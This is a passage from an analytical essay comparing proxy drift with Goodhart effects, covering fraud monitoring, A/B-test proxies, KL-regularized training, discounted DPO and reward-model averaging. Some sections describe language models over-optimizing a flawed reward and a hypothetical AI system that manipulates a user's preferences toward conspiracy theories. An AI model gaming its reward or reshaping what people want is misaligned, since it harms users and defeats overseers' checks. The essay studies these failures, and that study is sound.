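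Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, demonstrated this with 590,540 online payments, of which 3.5% were fraudulent. He trained a model on the first 30 days and monitored the following five 30-day periods without using the true outcomes. The monitoring combined three signals: changes in the model's scores, changes in the features, and the model's uncertainty. He introduced three kinds of artificial drift and counted a detection when the combined monitoring score was more than 0.05 below its level without drift:

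| What changed | Periods with a detection |
|---|---|
| The features | 5 of 5 |
| The features and the outcomes | 5 of 5 |
| The outcomes only | 0 of 5 |

To change only the outcomes, Solozobov relabelled more and more fraudulent payments as legitimate, until the apparent fraud rate was 0.2%. Because the features and the model were unchanged, the monitors received identical data and necessarily gave exactly the same readings as they had without drift. The experiment shows that these monitors can't detect a change in outcomes alone, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring would fail in practice. Real changes in fraud may also affect the features, which the monitors could detect.

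Some of the successful detections were arguably false alarms. Solozobov simulated drift in the features by adding random noise to three of them, and the monitors detected it immediately. But the noise did the model no measurable harm in the first period. Its F1 score, which combines how much fraud it catches with how often its alerts are correct, was 0.179 with the noise and 0.178 without it. The model was weak to begin with and may have had little accuracy to lose, but the result shows why a company shouldn't treat a change in the features as proof that its proxy has become less valid.

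*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) likewise concludes that no single measure is enough. Measures of the inputs don't detect changes that affect only the relationship between inputs and outcomes, and measures of that relationship don't detect changes in the inputs. Accuracy combines the effects of both kinds of change with those of the model's own adaptation. The paper also warns that two changes with similar statistical patterns may need quite different responses.

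Monitoring without outcomes may also make gaming look rarer than it is. Fraudsters have a reason to make their payments resemble ordinary ones, whereas an economic downturn or a change in the customer base will often alter the features. A bank that investigates only changes in the features could therefore find a lot of drift and little gaming, even if gaming does more damage. But this kind of monitoring can miss drift too. A hospital that looked only at its heart patients' recorded features, for example, would not have noticed that surgery was becoming safer.

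### Checking a proxy group by group

Some drift is easier to anticipate because it comes from the growth of a group already in the data, as in the earlier example with two groups. Users can look for such groups in advance.

*PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) presents a check of this kind for A/B tests, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product. Companies often can't wait to see which version retains more customers, so they rely on an early proxy such as clicks. Amudala divides users into segments and calculates the "fragility rate", the share of segments in which the proxy's effect has the opposite sign to the long-term effect across all users. The rate was 13% in 50 tests simulated with data from an advertising trial and 68% in 30 simulated with data from a video service.

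Even so, the best proxies led to the right decision in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests (97%). This isn't much of an achievement, because they led to choosing the new version every time, and the new version was better in the long run in all but one of the video tests. A company that ignored the data and always chose the new version would have done just as well.

The fragility rate can also mislead, because it compares a segment's proxy with the long-term effect on everyone, not on that segment. If a new version drives away the heaviest users and their clicks fall, the proxy is right about them, but the check still flags the segment as fragile. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because the video data covered only 7,176 users and Amudala did not correct for multiple comparisons. To predict the effect of a change in population, a company needs to compare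 the proxy with the long-term outcome within each segment.

Suppose a video service uses watch time as a proxy for satisfaction. Each extra unit of watch time goes with 1.0 more units of satisfaction among casual users but 0.5 fewer among heavy users, who may be watching out of habit. If the two groups are otherwise alike and a share h of users are heavy users, the overall slope is

1.0 × (1 − h) − 0.5 × h = 1 − 1.5h.

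When heavy users make up 10% of the total, the slope is 0.85 and the proxy looks good. The service can calculate that the slope will fall to 0.40 if heavy users reach 40%, and to zero if they reach two-thirds. It can then track their share daily instead of waiting for the next satisfaction survey.

Amudala did not test the effect of a change in the mix of users, although he recommends monitoring proxies over time because the mix may change. The same calculation can also help explain a failure after it happens. If heavy users have reached 40% but the slope has fallen to 0.25, the change in mix accounts for a drop of 0.45. Something else, perhaps a change in how casual users behave, must account for the other 0.15.

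This still doesn't establish whether the failure was drift or an effect of using the measure. Heavy users may have become more common because a competitor closed, or because the service drove casual users away by promoting whatever increased watch time. To find out, the service would need to know how its audience would have changed without those promotions, for example by turning them off for a random group of users. The check also covers only groups that someone thought to record, so it would miss a new disease.

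## Whether the same remedies work, and how drift and optimization combine

A company whose proxy is failing often can't tell whether drift or gaming is to blame. That would matter less if the same remedies worked for both. If they don't, people who rely on measures have a practical reason to classify drift separately from Goodhart effects.

### Goodhart remedies against drift

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests ways to reduce each of its four Goodhart effects. For regressional Goodhart, it suggests choosing a proxy that is more tightly correlated with the goal. This helps with drift only if the tighter correlation lasts. Suppose a lender finds that repayment has a correlation of 0.8 with phone-bill payments and 0.7 with payments on earlier loans. Phone-bill payments are the better proxy today, but payments on earlier loans may be safer over the next ten years because they don't depend on how phone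 companies treat late payers.

Garrabrant also recommends picking an option with one proxy and estimating its true value with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first one's. A second proxy can also reveal drift, because if two measures used to agree and now don't, at least one of them has changed. But both can drift together. COVID-19 can raise both a patient's temperature and heart rate, so a hospital that checked one against the other in 2020 might have missed the drift.

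Selecting by the proxy without trying to raise it avoids causal Goodhart but doesn't protect against drift. The hospitals never tried to raise anyone's sepsis score, and drift still affected it. Garrabrant's other suggestion, checking that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise it, helps a little against drift because it rules out proxies that are correlated with the goal only through a third factor, which might change. But a real cause can also become weaker. For example, poor heart function still makes surgery more dangerous, but by less than it did in 1995.

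Garrabrant names quantilization and regularization as remedies for extremal Goodhart. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of ordinary options instead of taking the best one. This makes no option more than ten times as likely as it would be in a random pick from all of them. If one option in 1,000 is disastrous, the chance of disaster is at most 1%, but if the world changes so that one in 20 is disastrous, the limit rises to 50%. Quantilization limits how much optimization multiplies a danger, but it can't stop the danger itself from growing. Regularization penalizes extreme or complicated solutions, which keeps the user near familiar cases but is little help when those cases have changed.

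Secrecy can prevent adversarial Goodhart, because people can't game a measure they don't know about. It doesn't prevent drift caused by a recession or a virus, and it may delay the discovery of drift. Nurses at the University of Michigan could complain about the sepsis alerts because they saw them. Garrabrant also mentions, without endorsing it, choosing a very simple proxy and optimizing it so hard that adversaries have no room to interfere, which would be about the worst thing to do if the proxy had drifted.

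### Drift remedies against gaming

Revalidation means collecting new records of both the proxy and the goal and checking whether they still match. It can detect a failure from any cause, provided the records of the goal have not been manipulated. For example, a school district could give a different exam to a random sample of pupils. If its usual test had become a poor measure of learning, the district would find this out whether teachers had drilled pupils for the test or the curriculum had changed. The district would need to keep the new exam secret only if it was worried about drilling.

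Recalibration adjusts predictions until they match actual outcomes on average, as the VA did every year with its mortality model. It can also undo the effect of gaming if everyone games equally. In Hennessy and Goodhart's ridge regression, lying raises every prediction by t/c, so the statistician can subtract t/c from all of them. This gives people no reason to lie more, because each extra lie still raises their prediction by the same amount.

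Recalibration works less well when some people can lie more easily than others. Suppose two loan applicants deserve scores of 60 and 70, and the first lies to raise their score to 80. If the lender subtracts the average inflation of 10 from both scores, they become 70 and 60. The average is now right, but the lender still prefers the wrong applicant. The lender could refit the whole rule, but applicants may then change what they lie about, and repeated retraining settles on a stable rule only if applicants respond weakly enough to each change.

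Re-norming resets a scale so that scores are relative to a recent reference group, as when a testing company sets the average back to 100. It requires no data on the goal, which makes it easy but risky. Suppose the average has risen to 110. If the test has become easier, re-norming corrects the scores. If pupils have learned more, it hides real progress. If schools have been coaching pupils for the test, re-norming hides the inflation and gives schools a new reason to keep coaching, because a school that stops will now score 90 instead of 100.

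### When the goal turns away from the proxy

Picture the proxy and the goal as two arrows of length 1 that at first point in the same direction. An optimizer moves a distance k along the proxy, and the gain in the goal is k times the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The goal then turns, for reasons unrelated to the optimizer:

| Angle between proxy and goal | Gain when k = 1 | Gain when k = 10 |
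|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 10 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 5 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.5 | −5 |

When the goal has turned by 60 degrees, a move of size k gains k/2 instead of k, so the loss is 0.5 units when k is 1 and 5 units when k is 10. At 120 degrees, the move does harm of k/2. Drift sets the angle and optimization sets k, and there is no loss if either is zero. Because their effects multiply, there is no meaningful way to divide the loss between them.

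Reducing k from 10 to 1 cuts the harm at 120 degrees from 5 to 0.5. At 60 degrees, where the old proxy still points partly toward the goal, the same reduction gives up most of the benefit. It doesn't change the angle in either case. To restore the proxy's validity, the user has to find out where the goal now points and turn the proxy to match.

Developers of language models make a similar choice when they train a model to earn a high reward but penalize it for departing from the original model. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, multiplied by a number λ. Suppose the original model's outputs follow a standard normal distribution in the plane of the two arrows, and the reward is the distance along the proxy. The best trade-off between reward and penalty moves the centre of the distribution by 1/λ, so k = 1/λ. Halving λ therefore doubles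 both the gain when the proxy is right and the harm when the goal has turned too far.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows with the proxy's error and with 1/λ. It also shows that, under mild assumptions, averaging n reward models shrinks the gap in proportion to 1/√n, so averaging 16 models would leave about a quarter of it. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between models. If all 16 were trained on ratings that people gave before their preferences changed, they would share the resulting errors, and averaging would not remove them.

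Even a rule for when to stop optimizing can go out of date. Karwowski and colleagues derive such a rule from the largest angle that a designer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward. The geometry is simple. If that angle is 30 degrees, a step within 60 degrees of the proxy's direction can't reduce the true reward, because it is less than 90 degrees away from the goal. An optimizer may start by heading straight along the proxy, but it has to bend away when it reaches the limits of what is possible, and it should stop once the bend is too great. If drift has meanwhile widened the angle from 30 to 60 degrees, only steps within 30 degrees of the proxy are safe, and the old rule will let the optimizer continue for too long. So this remedy for a Goodhart effect works only if someone also checks for drift. (Stopping early has its own cost, as Karwowski and colleagues point out, because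 it sometimes gives up true reward that further optimization would have earned.)

Optimization can also do serious damage without any drift. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, imagines a language model with three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Original probability | Chance of being acceptable | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
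| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a misleading feature that is strong in the third answer. Before training, an answer is acceptable with probability 0.743. Training multiplies each answer's probability by e<sup>r/λ</sup>, where r is its reward, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With λ = 0.1, training favours the first answer and acceptability rises to 0.82. At 0.03 it is 0.86. At 0.005 the third answer has most of the probability and acceptability falls to 0.55, and it approaches 0.4 as λ approaches zero.

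Moderate optimization is therefore better than none in Gans's example, but optimizing too far is dangerous. By contrast, after the goal has turned by 120 degrees, any movement along the proxy makes things worse.

### Applying preferences later

Gans also proposes handling changing goals by leaving the original model alone and choosing among its answers at the time of use, when the current goal is known. Suppose answer A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, while answer B scores 0.6 and 0.9. A company that gives helpfulness a weight of 80% prefers A, by a weighted score of 0.82 to 0.66, and trains its model until it almost always gives A. If new rules then raise the weight on safety to 70%, A's weighted score falls to 0.62. A company that had kept the original model could generate several drafts and pick B, which would now score 0.81.

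This works only if the company notices that the weights have changed, and generating extra drafts takes time and money. It also doesn't avoid Goodhart effects, because picking the draft with the highest reward is itself optimization. In the example with three answers, a company that picks the highest-reward draft out of 10 will choose the bad third answer 18% of the time, rising to 87% with 100 drafts. Picking the best of several drafts can also be a very efficient way to optimize. In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the highest reward theoretically possible for a given departure from the original model, while two common training methods fell well short.

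For companies that have to train preferences into a model, Gans recommends a larger λ, which limits the harm from both a changed goal and a flawed reward.

### Learning from old preferences

Developers often collect people's preferences over months or years and then train a model as if everyone had expressed them on the same day. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose giving old preferences less weight. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

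1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r(a) − r(b))</sup>),

where r is the reward for each answer. If a's reward is higher by 1, people choose it about 73% of the time. In the time-varying version, r can be different at each time step. Son and colleagues don't assume any particular pattern of change, only an upper limit on its total amount.

Their method modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. A comparison made s steps before the most recent one gets a weight of γ<sup>s</sup>, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, the weight halves about every 14 steps.

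Suppose people chose long answers over short ones 73% of the time for 80 steps, then chose long answers only 27% of the time for the last 20. With equal weights, a model would estimate that people choose long answers 64% of the time. With γ = 0.95, the last 20 steps carry about 65% of the weight, and the estimate is 43%. That is still well above the true 27%, but the model now correctly favours short answers.

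If preferences haven't changed, faster forgetting makes the estimates less accurate. With this weighting, 100 steps contain only about as much information as 39 equally weighted steps, so random errors in the estimates are about 1.6 times as large. An optimizer can exploit those errors, so a remedy for drift can make a Goodhart effect worse. Halving Son and colleagues' theoretical upper bound on the lost reward also takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for standard methods that assume stable preferences.

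In the simplest experiment, the direction of the preferences turned by 90 degrees between steps 33 and 66 out of 100. Ordinary DPO did worst at predicting the new preferences. The discounted version did much better, as did a version that dropped old data, though that version needed more training to catch up.

They also tested the method on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one test, the preferences gradually changed from those of survey respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The discounted method predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that assume stability. Telling the model the date of each comparison made little difference. In another test, the researchers switched abruptly from one automatic judge to another that often disagreed with it. When the switch came late and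 affected most comparisons, the discounted method did better by as much as 20 percentage points. With no drift, it did as well as ordinary DPO.

The researchers simulated all of this drift, and some of the changes were more extreme than real ones are likely to be. For one dataset, they also calculated γ from the date of the change, which developers wouldn't normally know. Knowing the date may not matter much, since in the simplest experiment any γ from 0.5 to 0.9 led to similar final accuracy.

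Discounting older data can make the model worse when the recent data are corrupted. Suppose people still like long answers, but for the last 20 steps the company has paid reviewers per comparison, so they choose the short answer to finish sooner. The records are identical to those in the earlier example, and discounting again shifts the model towards short answers, this time wrongly. The newest data are usually the best after drift, but the oldest may be the best after gaming, so a developer who can't tell which has happened doesn't know which data to trust.

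Later work tries to get more information from the feedback. Keswani and colleagues note that standard training methods, with or without a separate reward model, assume stable preferences, and they recommend following the same people over time to see whether their preferences really change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) adds the time people take to answer. A choice between two answers shows only which one someone prefers, but a quick choice suggests a strong preference. The paper shows theoretically that this extra signal lets a reward model adapt to preferences absent from its training data. Response times would not expose the hurried reviewers, though, because their quick choices would look like strong preferences.

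*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for asking people to rate advice again later. Ratings collected during a conversation reward whatever gets immediate approval, and they can mislead when the consequences of advice take weeks to appear. Asking again might help with both drift and optimization, since a later rating can record a change of mind and is harder to win with flattery. But it is slow, and a person's later opinion may reflect new circumstances rather than the quality of the advice.

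### When a system changes what people want

Updating a proxy to match people's current preferences is a risky remedy for drift if the system can influence those preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The reward is −100 the first time the system shows him conspiracy theories and +100 each time after that. A system that tries to maximize total reward, judged at each step by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore start to influence him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

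Revalidation would not catch this, because a new survey would show that the system is giving Bob exactly what he wants. In terms of the two arrows, the system has closed the angle by turning the goal towards the proxy. Periodic retraining may not help either, because Bob will keep asking for conspiracy theories. Discounting his old preferences would erase the evidence that he once objected.

The paper defines influence by comparing how a person's preferences develop with how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. This resembles the counterfactual test for proxy drift. A developer has good reason to update the proxy if the preferences would have changed anyway, but if the system changed them, updating the proxy may reward the system for manipulating people.

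One remedy is to judge the system by the preferences people would have had without it. This allows for drift and discounts the system's influence on those preferences, but it does so even when the influence is good, as a tutor's can be. It can also do harm. Suppose Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would never pursue it without encouragement. A system that judged his life by that ambition would push him into poetry, which he would then hate.

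This is one of eight possible objectives that the paper compares, and all of them have faults. Sticking to people's initial preferences can lock those preferences in. A system that acts only when every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction often has no action it can take. Limiting how far ahead the system plans limits optimization and prevents some slow manipulation. But a system that plans only one step ahead will still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

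### Do the remedies divide along the same line?

Drift and Goodhart effects share some remedies but not all. Secrecy helps only when somebody might respond to the measure, and discounting old data mainly helps with drift. Revalidation detects both problems, and weaker optimization limits the damage from both. Recalibration can correct a uniform error from either cause, but not errors in how the measure ranks people.

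The existing Goodhart variants also need different remedies from one another, since secrecy is useless against regressional Goodhart and a closer proxy may be no harder to game. This weakens the practical argument for separate categories. Users most need to know whether the proxy still points towards the goal, and whether people or systems will respond to a correction. The cause of the failure is often good evidence of whether they will respond. For example, a loan applicant might change their behaviour when a lender changes its rule, but a virus won't change its behaviour because a hospital has recalibrated its sepsis score.
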